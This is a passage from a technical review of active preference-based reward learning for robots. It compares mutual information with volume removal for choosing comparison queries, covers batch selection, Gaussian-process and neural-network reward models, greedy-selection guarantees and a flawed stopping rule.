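The formula above is awkward to use directly because the robot would have to compute a new posterior for each possible answer to every candidate query and then measure its entropy, which is difficult when there are many weights. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the same quantity can be rewritten using only entropies of the answer. They apply this version to preferences, treating each comparison as a yes-or-no question about whether the first item beats the second.

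The rearrangement takes three lines. In the first two, "average" means the average over both the weights and the answer, where w is drawn from the current distribution and the answer is then drawn from the answer model for that w.

I = average of log₂ [P(w | q, Q) / P(w)]

I = average of log₂ [P(q | Q, w) / P(q | Q)]

I = H(q | Q) − average over w of H(q | Q, w)

The first line writes out the two entropies and combines their logarithms. The second uses Bayes' rule, P(w | q, Q) = P(w) × P(q | Q, w) / P(q | Q). Dividing by P(w) leaves the ratio shown. The third line splits the logarithm of that ratio into two parts, each of which is an entropy of the answer.

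The robot can compute the last line from the current distribution and the answer model, without working out hypothetical posteriors. For a pair of trajectories, each entropy is that of a coin with a known probability of heads. Take the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1) again. The robot expects each answer with probability 0.5, so H(q | Q) is 1 bit. Someone with weights A or B would answer with 95% reliability, which gives an entropy of 0.28 bits, and someone with weights C would give each answer with probability 0.5, which gives 1 bit. The average over the three weights is 0.52 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 bits, the same value as the first form gave.

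The calculation also works for continuous weights, with integrals in place of the sums. The entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units, but mutual information is the difference between two entropies, so that dependence cancels. Changing a feature's units therefore doesn't change the mutual information, as long as the designer converts the prior to match.

### The robot should be unsure and the person sure

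Bıyık and colleagues center their argument on an interpretation of the rearranged formula. H(q | Q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The average of H(q | Q, w) is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable their answer would be even to someone who knew their weights exactly. A query scores high when the robot can't predict the answer but the person could easily give it.

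For a pair, volume removal and the robot's uncertainty both depend only on p̄ and both rise as p̄ approaches 0.5, so they rank all pairs in the same order. Mutual information subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's. This removes the unpredictability that comes from noise in the answer and leaves the part that comes from not knowing the weights.

*Asking Easy Questions* illustrates the problem with a household robot learning how fast to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal can lead it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody could see the difference between those speeds. The robot could instead ask about 2 or 8. Their midpoint is also 5, so a correct answer would divide the range at the same place, and volume removal scores the two questions equally.

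Mutual information is much lower for the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second than for the choice between 2 and 8. Suppose the person's reward drops by 1 for every metre per second between the robot's speed and their favourite speed, and β is 1. (This reward is not a weighted sum of speed, but the criterion works the same way.) Someone whose favourite is 3 metres per second would choose correctly between 4.9 and 5.1 only 55% of the time, and between 2 and 8 about 98% of the time. Averaged over all favourite speeds, the answer to the first question gives 0.007 bits of information and the answer to the second gives 0.76. The robot would need more than a hundred answers to questions like the first to collect as much information as it expects from one answer to the second.

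### Four queries scored both ways

The table compares the two criteria on different kinds of question for the cup-carrying robot, using the same three equally likely candidates with β = 3.

| ΔΦ | What the person compares | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Two identical trajectories | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
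| (0.1, −0.1) | One slightly slower, one slightly further away | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | One much slower, one much further away | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | One both much slower and much further away | 0.225 | 0.219 | 0.006 | 0.07 |

Volume removal gives the top three rows the same score, so a robot that used it might ask the most informative of the four questions or might show the same clip twice.

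The pair with ΔΦ = (0.1, −0.1) poses the same trade-off as the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1), at a tenth of the scale. The two would be equally informative if people never made mistakes. With β = 3, however, someone with weights A picks the slower trajectory 57% of the time in the small version and 95% of the time in the large one, and the large version provides 45 times as much mutual information. Mutual information falls faster than the difference in features because, for small differences, it is roughly proportional to the square of the difference.

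In the last row, one trajectory is better on both features, so a person with any of the three candidate weights would choose it with a probability of at least 95%. Both criteria give this pair a low score. The answer could still be slightly informative, because a person with weights C would make slightly fewer mistakes than the others, so a mistake would make C a little less likely.

### Are informative questions really easy?

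Bıyık and colleagues claim that choosing questions by mutual information produces easy questions "without any additional easiness term". The formula indeed has no such term. The robot chooses questions in order to learn, and it avoids hard ones only because their answers are noisy. Ease is therefore a by-product, and how easy the questions are depends on the situation.

The easiest question can be a poor one. In the table, the pair with ΔΦ = (1, 1) leaves the person least uncertain, at 0.22 bits, but its answer carries almost no information. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants easier questions could give the person's uncertainty more weight in the formula. In the example, the robot would keep choosing ΔΦ = (1, −1) until it weighted the person's uncertainty about 2.6 times as heavily as its own. Above that weight, it would switch to the easiest question, whose answer it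 can already predict. With any weight other than 1, the score is also no longer the expected fall in entropy.

The formula averages the person's uncertainty over everyone the robot thinks it might be talking to, so a question can score well even if some of those people would have to guess. ΔΦ = (1, −1) is the best of the four questions, but a person with weights C would be guessing. The robot can't check first whether the person has weights C, because that is what it is trying to learn. The paper's introduction describes the favoured questions as ones people can answer confidently whatever their preferences are. That is true of the ideal question, where each possible person is certain, but not of this one.

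Questions also tend to get harder to answer as the robot learns. Suppose it has narrowed the weights down to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which are equally likely. People with these two sets of weights want nearly the same thing, so any question that separates them has to concern a trade-off that both find close. The pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1) carries 0.06 bits of information, though either person would pick the option that suits them better only 65% of the time. A pair that differs only in slowness, with ΔΦ = (1, 0), is much easier, since both would pick the slower trajectory at least 86% of the time, but it carries only 0.006 bits.

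This follows from the mathematics. Once the robot's distribution is narrow, the mutual information of a pair is approximately

I ≈ β² p(1 − p) V / (2 ln 2),

where p is the probability that the person picks the first trajectory and V is the variance of w·ΔΦ over the distribution. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. Among pairs with the same V, the most informative one is therefore the one the person finds hardest. Early on, the robot can ask about large differences between very different kinds of people, and informative questions really are easier. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, mutual information reduced wrong answers especially in the early queries, which fits this pattern.

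In the formula, an "easy" question is one whose answer has little noise under the answer model. With the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is easy only when one trajectory has a much higher reward than the other. The model assumes that the person sees every feature of both clips correctly, but in practice they may have to watch two long movements and remember the first while judging the second. Bıyık quotes a participant from an earlier experiment who found it hard to see what the choices were about and wanted to know which movement avoided collisions better. Bıyık takes the remark as evidence that volume removal asks hard questions. But the participant was having trouble perceiving a feature, and a robot using mutual information with the same answer model would not have accounted for that either.

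The result also depends on β. If the robot assumes β is 30 when it is really 3, it scores the pair with ΔΦ = (0.1, −0.1) at 0.48 bits and treats it as a good question, although the person's answers will be close to random. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the model of the person limits their approach, and propose learning a separate model for each user.

The preference for easy questions disappears if noise doesn't depend on the question. Suppose people choose the better option 95% of the time, however close the two are, and toss a coin only when they are exactly equal. Their uncertainty is then 0.29 bits for every query without an exact tie. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the robot asks the question whose answer it is least sure of. In the cup-carrying example, the pairs with ΔΦ = (0.1, −0.1) and ΔΦ = (1, −1) would both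 score 0.48 bits. The preference also disappears if the robot assumes that people never make mistakes, because their uncertainty is then zero. Under either assumption, the robot could ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

Statisticians call this simpler rule maximum entropy sampling. Houlsby and colleagues explain that it was designed for problems in which the noise is the same for every observation, and that it fails when the noise varies, because it doesn't separate the model's uncertainty from noise in the answers. It did badly when they tested it on an artificial classification problem with a block of noisy points along the boundary between the two classes. On many of the real data sets, it did about as well as mutual information, which they took as a sign that those data sets contained little noise.

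The advantage of mutual information over volume removal depends largely on the assumption that people answer less reliably when the options are close. This is much more plausible than assuming that they are equally reliable on every question. But it is still part of the answer model, and the robot can avoid hard questions only if the model includes what makes them hard.

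## How is the best question found and computed in practice?

To estimate mutual information, the robot averages over M samples from its posterior, which the Metropolis–Hastings walk already supplies. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues give the estimate as

I ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | Q, w) log₂ [ M × P(q | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(q | Q, w′) ],

where w and w′ both run over the samples. The fraction divides the probability of an answer under one sample by its average over all of them. If every sample gives the answer the same probability, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the answer adds nothing to the score. The hand calculations with candidates A, B and C used this formula with M = 3. The estimate approaches the true value as M grows, and it takes about as much work as volume removal.

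For a robot that chooses from a fixed pool of pairs, the whole procedure is:

1. Generate the pool once, and store the feature difference ΔΦ of every pair.
2. Draw M weights from the current posterior.
3. For every pair and every sampled w, use the Bradley–Terry formula to compute the probability that the person picks the first trajectory.
4. For each pair, average the M probabilities and take the entropy of that average. This is the robot's uncertainty.
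5. For each pair, take the entropy of each of the M probabilities and average the results. This is the person's uncertainty.
6. Subtract the person's uncertainty from the robot's, and show the person the pair with the highest result.
7. Update the posterior with the answer and return to step 2.

With 500,000 candidate pairs and 100 samples, step 3 needs 50 million answer probabilities for each question. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* used a pool of that size with 1,000 samples, or 500 million probabilities per question. Each probability takes only one multiplication per feature, a sum and an exponential, and a computer can work on many pairs at once. Step 2 is harder to speed up because each move in the random walk starts where the previous one ended.

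### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose the robot draws 100 samples from the three equally likely candidates and scores the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1). The pair's true score is 0.48 bits, but the estimate will typically be off by about 0.03 bits because the samples won't contain exactly a third of each candidate. With 1,000 samples, the typical error falls to 0.01 bits.

An error of 0.03 hardly matters for one question, but the robot picks the highest of 500,000 estimates, so it is more likely to pick a question whose error is positive. If every question in the pool were really worth 0.48 bits and the errors were independent, the highest estimate would be about 0.64. In practice, the robot scores every pair with the same samples, and similar pairs get similar errors, so the overestimate is smaller but doesn't disappear.

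This exaggeration has a limited effect on the choice of question, since a question that ranks first by luck is usually still a good one. Two identical clips can't rank first this way, because they score exactly 0 with any set of samples. The exaggeration matters more if the robot uses the score itself, for example to decide whether another question is worth the person's time. To correct it, the robot can rescore the top hundred pairs with 10,000 new samples, which takes only a million more probabilities. The samples have to be new, because reusing the old ones would keep the errors that put those pairs at the top.

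### Choosing from a pool or building new trajectories

Sadigh and colleagues' system built each pair by adjusting the actions directly with an optimiser, rather than choosing from a pool. In principle this can find a better question than any in a pool. But an arm with seven joints that moves for 20 time steps has 140 numbers per trajectory, so for a pair the optimiser has to search 280 dimensions, plus the starting position.

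This search is slow and often stops at a poor local optimum. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, it took 36 to 146 seconds per question on four simulated tasks, and it was too slow to include on a fifth, with a robot arm. It also learned poorly on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket, and the researchers blame the optimiser. Bıyık and Sadigh had seen the same failure on both tasks in 2018.

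The pool-based methods in the 2024 comparison took about 3 to 4 seconds per question, averaged over batches of ten, so one pass through the pool took about half a minute. On the driving task, where the optimiser needed 36 seconds, nearly all of the speed-up came from choosing questions in batches.

A pool also limits the robot's questions to the trajectories it contains. Researchers often generate these from random actions, and most of them are dull. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* describes cars that creep back and forth and a tossing robot that never touches the object. This is less of a problem when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the robot can learn the weights by comparing two bad trajectories, as long as the pool covers a wide range of feature differences.

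Without an accurate simulator, a robot can generate candidates with a dynamics model, a neural network trained to predict how the robot's state changes after each action. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) take candidates from the robot's own planning. The planner tries many action sequences inside the model, keeps the most promising ones, varies them and repeats. The system saves trajectories from every round, so the pool contains both poor and good attempts. It then chooses pairs from the pool by mutual information. The person can judge movements the robot has never carried out, which is safer than having the robot try them first.

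In a simple maze, their system reached a 100% success rate after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, an earlier method without a dynamics model, needed 200. Both used 60 answers from a simulated person who made no mistakes. But before those training runs, the new system used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics model, while PEBBLE used 150 exploratory runs, so the new system saves runs overall only if the robot reuses the model for several people or tasks. Liu and colleagues didn't test their system with randomly chosen pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the choice of questions contributed.

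### Asking several questions before updating

In batch selection, the robot chooses several questions before it sees the answer to any of them. The person waits once per batch instead of once per question, and several people with similar preferences can answer at the same time. But the robot can't use earlier answers in a batch to choose later questions in that batch.

Simply taking the ten highest-scoring pairs in the pool tends to give ten nearly identical questions. A small change in ΔΦ changes the score only slightly, so in a pool of 500,000 the top pair's closest neighbours will score almost as high.

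Asking near-duplicate questions wastes answers because each repeat adds less information. In the three-candidate example, the first answer to the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1) provides 0.48 bits, and asking again adds only 0.26. No number of repeats can teach the robot more than the 1.58 bits of uncertainty it started with. Ten questions about unrelated uncertainties, each providing 0.48 bits, would provide 4.8 bits in total.

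Ideally the robot would score whole batches by the mutual information between the weights and all ten answers together. But there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from just 200. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) instead keep the 200 pairs with the highest individual scores and select ten that are far apart in ΔΦ. They compared four ways of doing this:

- **Greedy selection** takes the ten highest scores and ignores similarity.
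- **Medoids** sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each.
- **Boundary medoids** does the same, but only with pairs on the outer edge of the set.
- **Successive elimination** finds the two most similar pairs, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

The 2024 paper adds a method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. For two questions with scores s₁ and s₂, the simplest version gives the set a value of

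s₁² s₂² (1 − S²),

where S measures their similarity and runs from nearly 0 for very different questions to 1 for identical ones. A pair of duplicates has a value of 0 however high its scores are. If the robot has already picked one question, a second with a similarity of 0.99 to it would need about seven times the score of one with a similarity of 0.1 to be chosen instead. For larger sets, the value is the determinant of a table of scores and similarities. The robot starts with the highest-scoring question and keeps adding whichever one raises the determinant most.

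The researchers tested these methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 randomly generated sets of true weights for each. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the spacecraft task. Successive elimination came second overall, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. The top two methods generally did better than simulated annealing, a general-purpose optimisation method used to search directly for the best batch, when it had no more time than the slowest of the others. The simulated people made no mistakes, so the ranking might differ with noisy answers, because repeating a question is then more useful.

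In both papers, the distance between questions depends on the order of the clips within each question. Swapping the two clips turns ΔΦ into −ΔΦ but leaves the question the same. The distance between the two versions is still large, so a batch could contain both. In successive elimination, a designer could prevent this by measuring the distance to both ΔΦ and −ΔΦ and using the smaller one.

Choosing questions in batches requires some extra questions. Bıyık and Sadigh's clearest test of this used an artificial system in which the optimiser could set the features directly, so it could easily find good questions. In that test, the method that chose one question at a time learned more per answer than any batch method. Batch methods learned more per minute on the other tasks. The 2024 paper suggests starting with small batches, because early answers change the posterior most, and making them larger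 later.

Ten people also answered 150 questions each on two simulated tasks. The robot chose the questions by successive elimination, with volume removal as the score. The learned driving looked sensible after 70 questions, and the tossing after 100. Most people had similar driving preferences, but one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The study shows that batches can work with real people, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many more or fewer questions they need.

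### Gaussian-process rewards

With a weighted sum, more of a feature is either always better or always worse, so it can't represent many ordinary preferences, such as liking a moderate speed. A Gaussian process is a more flexible model that gives every trajectory an uncertain reward and assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. An answer about two trajectories therefore changes the robot's estimates for others like them.

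There are no longer any weights to sample. The robot could sample whole reward functions, but it would need many reward values for every trajectory in the pool. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this with a formula. Let m be the expected difference in reward between the two trajectories and s the standard deviation of that difference, in units where the noise in the person's answers has a standard deviation of 1. Then

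I ≈ h(F(m / √(s² + 1))) − (C / √(s² + C²)) × exp(−m² / (2(s² + C²))).

Here h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that replaces the Bradley–Terry formula as the answer model. C is √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04. As before, the first term is the robot's uncertainty and the second is the person's.

If the robot expects the two rewards to be equal (m = 0), the score is 0.28 bits when s is 1 and 0.67 bits when s is 3. If it expects a difference of 3 (m = 3) and s is 1, the score is 0.04 bits, because the robot can already predict the answer. The formula needs a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, such as the Laplace approximation. Its only other approximation replaces the person's entropy curve with a bell curve that never differs from it by more than 0.003 bits.

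Houlsby and colleagues fit their model to the difference between two items. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) fits the reward itself, so the robot can also score a single trajectory, and adapts the formula for choosing questions. The printed formula mistakenly uses a noise variance of 2σ² in the first term but σ² in the second, which makes the person look more reliable than the model assumes. If the rewards are already known to differ by exactly 2σ, the question should score 0, but the printed formula gives it 0.24 bits. The 2023 journal version has the same formula, though the software may not use it.

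The researchers tested the method with ten people who taught a robot arm a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores, and the robot had to learn which shots they preferred from only two features, speed and angle. After 15 questions per method, the results were:

| Reward model | Choice of questions | Correct predictions of new answers | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
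|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Mutual information | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Mutual information | 62% | 3.4 |

Both the flexible reward and the choice of questions helped, and the differences from the top row were statistically significant. But each person answered only five test questions, and the task suited the Gaussian process. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so a robot using one could never learn to prefer a target in the middle.

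The Gaussian process's flexibility is less useful when there are many features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) added a task with a simulated swimming robot and ten features. When the true reward was a weighted sum of the features, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 questions, though it had caught up on two tasks with fewer features.

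### Neural-network rewards

A neural network can learn a reward from the robot's raw state, without a list of hand-chosen features. Even a small network, with two layers of 64 units and 17 inputs, has over 5,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Metropolis–Hastings is far too slow to explore that many. The mutual-information estimate still works, because it needs only a set of plausible reward models and the probability that each one gives to an answer, but that set is hard to get.

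The most common solution is to train an ensemble of several networks from different random starting points and treat them as samples. Designers typically use five, which makes the estimate coarse, and the robot has to retrain all five as answers come in. With dropout, the robot trains a single network while randomly switching off some of its units, and keeps switching units off when it makes predictions, so each random pattern acts as a different sample. This takes less computation than an ensemble, but researchers disagree about how well the patterns represent real uncertainty.

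Zhou and Biyik proposed another approach, PreferenceEKF, in September 2026. It relies on earlier findings that a network can often learn a task by changing its parameters in far fewer directions than it has parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network briefly on eight answered questions, and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the parameters moved. Any setting of 200 numbers, z, now defines a complete network with parameters θ = Az + θ*, where A contains the directions and θ* is the last snapshot.
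3. Start with a Gaussian distribution over z, centred on zero.
4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a network, and use these networks to choose a question by mutual information.
5. Update the Gaussian with the person's answer, discard the answer and return to step 4.

The covariance matrix for 5,000 parameters would have 25 million entries. For z it has 40,000.

In step 5, the extended Kalman filter updates its estimate of z from the person's answer, y, which is 1 if they pick the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of z, and p̂ the predicted probability that y is 1. The update is

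H = β p̂(1 − p̂) × (gradient of R₁ − gradient of R₂)

K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + V)

new μ = μ + K(y − p̂)

new Σ = Σ − KHΣ.

H is how much the prediction changes when z changes slightly. K, the Kalman gain, sets how far a surprising answer moves the mean. V is the assumed variance of the noise in the answer, and Zhou and Biyik set it to 0.07. They also add a little variance to Σ before each update so that the filter's uncertainty never shrinks to zero.

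The fixed V is a rough approximation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of an answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two options are equally good. Suppose z is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, the difference in reward is 2z, and β is 1. If the person picks the first trajectory, one pass of the filter cuts the variance of z to 0.22, but Bayes' rule would cut it only to 0.63. Zhou and Biyik repeat the calculation five times per answer, each time around the new mean, which raises the variance to about 0.44, still too low. They tuned V by experiment and report that performance is sensitive to it.

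The tests of PreferenceEKF covered 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a hand that twirls a pen and maze navigation. A simulated person answered 60 questions after the initial eight and made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of them. The four alternatives were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and a method that samples only the last layer of the network. The table compares how well the methods predicted new answers throughout learning, measured by average log-likelihood. In the last column, both methods choose their questions by mutual information.

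| Method | Gain from choosing questions instead of drawing them at random | PreferenceEKF's lead over this method |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF predicted answers better than three of the alternatives and about as well as last-layer sampling. It took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling, and was about five times as fast as the ensemble. Much of the speed comes from updating on only the latest answer, while the other methods retrained on all the answers.

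However, choosing questions by mutual information gave PreferenceEKF no statistically significant advantage over random questions. Going by the figures in the table, PreferenceEKF with random questions did about 0.04 better than the ensemble with chosen ones. On these tasks, how the robot represented and updated its uncertainty mattered more than which questions it asked.

The results with real people were weaker. Zhou and Biyik also trained the models on answers that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these answers well or did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers differed from one another in their preferences, which a single Gaussian can't represent. The test can't rule out other explanations, such as workers making mistakes that the answer model doesn't account for.

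Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour either. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots with the learned rewards on the 12 simulated tasks, performance was about the same for all five methods, and close to that of robots trained on the true reward.

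## How many questions should be asked, and is it enough to plan one at a time?

The best second question usually depends on the first answer, so a robot that planned all its questions in advance would need a tree of them, with one first question, a second question for each of the two possible answers, four third questions, and so on. To ask ten questions, the robot would have to choose 1,023 in advance. If it chose each one from a pool of 500,000 pairs, the number of possible plans would have more than 5,800 digits.

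Bıyık and colleagues note that finding the best series of questions is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove that for some problems of this kind, even getting close to the best plan is intractable. Most systems therefore use greedy selection, in which they choose the best next question, update on the answer and choose again. Lindley proposed the same rule for experiments. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) warns that greedy selection can miss the best series, because a less informative first question sometimes makes much better ones possible later.

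### Diminishing returns

The main argument for greedy selection is that questions have diminishing returns. The mathematical name for this is submodularity. Let f(S) be the information in the answers to a set of questions S, and let T be a larger set that contains S. Then f is submodular if, for any further question Q,

f(S and Q) − f(S) ≥ f(T and Q) − f(T).

A question never adds more information to a longer list of questions than to a shorter one. In the cup-carrying example, asking a question once gave 0.48 bits, and repeating it added only 0.26.

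Mutual information is submodular if each answer depends only on the weights and the question, which the update rule already assumes. The information in a set of answers is their joint entropy minus the sum of the person's uncertainty about each answer. The joint entropy grows more slowly as the set gets larger, because earlier answers help to predict later ones.

Diminishing returns limit how far greedy selection can fall behind the best list of k questions. Suppose that list carries F bits, and the robot has collected G bits so far. Asking all k questions now would bring its total to at least F, so by diminishing returns their individual values must add up to at least F − G. At least one of them is therefore worth at least (F − G)/k, and the greedy choice is at least as good. Each greedy question closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after ℓ questions the gap is at most e^(−ℓ/k) ×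 F.

After k questions, greedy selection has gathered at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the information in the best list of k questions. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves this for choosing a fixed set of observations. Bıyık and colleagues state a more general form, in which greedy selection gathers 1 − ε of the information in the best series if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions. To be sure of getting 95% of the information in the best ten questions, the robot would have to ask 30.

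These are worst cases, and the scores often give a tighter limit. Suppose a list of 20 questions gives 6 bits of information, and no further question would add more than 0.1 bits. Any other list of 20 can then give at most 8 bits, because adding all its questions to the first list would add at most 2 bits.

The guarantee holds only if the robot chooses from a finite set of queries and the scores have no sampling error. A robot that builds its own trajectories with an optimiser doesn't meet the first condition, and its search may stop well short of the best question. Sampling error matters less. Under a bound from Golovin and Krause, if each chosen question is within 0.03 bits of the best one available, the guarantee weakens by at most 0.03 bits per question, or 0.9 bits over 30 questions.

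### When later questions depend on earlier answers

The 2019 guarantee compares greedy selection with the best list of questions fixed in advance, which can be a very weak standard. The guarantee still holds when the robot updates after every answer, because the argument about closing the gap to that list works on average over the answers.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely ways to split the weight between slowness and distance, and the person always answers correctly. Each query tests whether the weight on distance is above some threshold. Ten thresholds fixed in advance divide the possibilities into 11 groups, so the answers carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A robot that chooses each threshold after hearing the last answer can halve the range every time and gain 10 bits from ten queries. Greedy selection does this, but the guarantee is only for 63% of 3.5 bits.

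Golovin and Krause prove that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of what the best branching plan would achieve with the same number of questions, if the objective is adaptive submodular. An objective is adaptive submodular when the expected value of asking a question never rises as more answers come in. They show that volume removal has this property when people make no mistakes.

Mutual information is not adaptively submodular, because an answer can make the next question more informative. In the earlier example, the robot gives candidate A a probability of 0.95 and candidate B 0.05, and expects 0.17 bits from the pair with ΔΦ = (1, −1). If the person gives the unexpected answer, the two candidates become about equally likely, and asking the same question again is worth 0.72 bits. Averaged over both answers, the second question is still worth less than the first, so ordinary submodularity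 holds.

Bıyık and colleagues wrote in 2019 that mutual information had the same theoretical guarantees as volume removal. Bıyık later corrected this, noting that mutual information is "only submodular, but not *adaptive* submodular". Volume removal therefore has the stronger guarantee, even though it gives its top score to a comparison of two identical clips.

Without this property, the robot also loses a way to save computation. If scores could only fall, it could skip any question whose old score was already below the best new one. Golovin and Krause found that this shortcut made greedy selection roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems. With mutual information, a surprising answer can raise a question's score, so a robot using the shortcut might skip the best question.

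Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, instead designed a selection criterion, called EC², that does have the property. It links every pair of hypotheses that the robot needs to tell apart. In the basic version, described in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021), a link's weight is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. With three equally likely candidates, each of the three links weighs 1/9. An answer that rules out B cuts B's two links. The robot asks the question that it expects to cut the most weight.

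The basic version doesn't work with the Bradley–Terry model, because no answer rules out a set of weights completely, so every comparison would score 0. Golovin, Krause and Ray extended the approach to persistent noise, where a person who answers a question wrongly would give the same wrong answer every time. Their method needs at most a certain multiple of the number of questions in the best plan, and that multiple grows with the square of a logarithm. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that with noisy answers, even asking every available question may leave some chance of error.

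Such guarantees can also be too loose to be useful. Golovin and Krause show that if a person makes no mistakes, greedy volume removal needs on average at most (ln N + 1)² times as many questions as the best plan to identify one of N equally likely hypotheses. For the 1,024 splits above, that factor is 63, even though greedy selection is optimal there.

Planning ahead probably matters less as the robot learns. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) shows that for linear measurements with Gaussian noise, greedy selection is not always optimal, but it is when the robot can measure along the main directions of its uncertainty. In this setting, the uncertainty left after a measurement doesn't depend on the result, so a branching plan has no advantage over a fixed list. Comparisons become more like these measurements once the posterior is narrow and roughly Gaussian.

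### The stopping rule

Every question takes some of the person's time, so at some point the robot should stop. Bıyık and colleagues give each query a cost c(Q) and subtract it from the mutual information I(Q). The robot asks the question with the highest net value, I(Q) − c(Q), and stops when

max over Q of [I(Q) − c(Q)] < 0.

They present this as an optimal rule, claiming that the robot should stop if and only if the best net value is negative. The proof that it should stop has four steps:

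1. Take any list of questions the robot could still ask. The total information is the information in the first answer, plus what the second adds to the first, and so on.
2. Because of diminishing returns, each question adds at most what it would provide if the robot asked it now.
3. The net value of each question is therefore at most the best net value now, which is negative.
4. A sum of negative numbers is negative, so no list is worth asking.

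If some question has a net value of zero or more, asking it and then stopping is at least as good as stopping now.

The first half of the proof has a gap, because it only considers lists fixed in advance. Suppose there are three unknowns, v, b₀ and b₁, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and three possible questions:

| Question | What the answer reveals | Information (bits) | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
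| A | v | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | b₀ if v = 0, otherwise a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 1 | b₁ if v = 1, otherwise a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Every question has a negative net value, so the robot stops under the rule. But if the robot asks A first, it learns which of the other two questions will get a real answer. That question provides a full bit of information at a cost of 0.6, for a net value of 0.4. Asking A and then that question has a total net value of −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, so the robot should have continued.

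Step 2 of the proof is correct for any particular question. After A, question 0 is worth 1 bit half the time and nothing the other half, so it is still worth 0.5 bits on average. A fixed list of A and question 0 has a net value of −0.2, as the proof implies. The branching plan does better because it includes question 0 only when that question is worth 1 bit.

This example uses a general answer model that isn't Bradley–Terry, but the rule can also fail with ordinary comparisons. The earlier robot gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05. If each question costs 0.18 bits, the robot stops under the rule, because no pair is worth more than the 0.17 bits from ΔΦ = (1, −1). But it could ask about that pair anyway, and repeat the question only if the first answer is unexpected. This happens 9% of the time, and the second question then has a net value of 0.54 bits. The plan's net value is therefore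 about −0.01 + 0.05 = 0.04 bits.

The gain is small, but the situation is common. A robot that is fairly confident but could be wrong may benefit from one more check. The rule can make the robot stop too early but never too late. Bıyık's thesis repeats the "if and only if" claim, even though it also states that mutual information is not adaptive submodular.

A designer can reduce the problem by having the robot look two questions ahead before it stops. For each promising question and each possible answer, the robot would update its distribution and find the best follow-up. With 100 first questions, this takes 200 passes through the pool instead of one, but only when the robot is about to stop. Looking two questions ahead would be enough in both examples above, but it would miss cases where only a plan of three or more questions is worthwhile.

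### The stopping rule in simulation

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with simulated people on four tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object and reaching with a robot arm. They used a cost that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature, on the grounds that people may find such pairs easier to interpret:

c(Q) = c₀ − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference).

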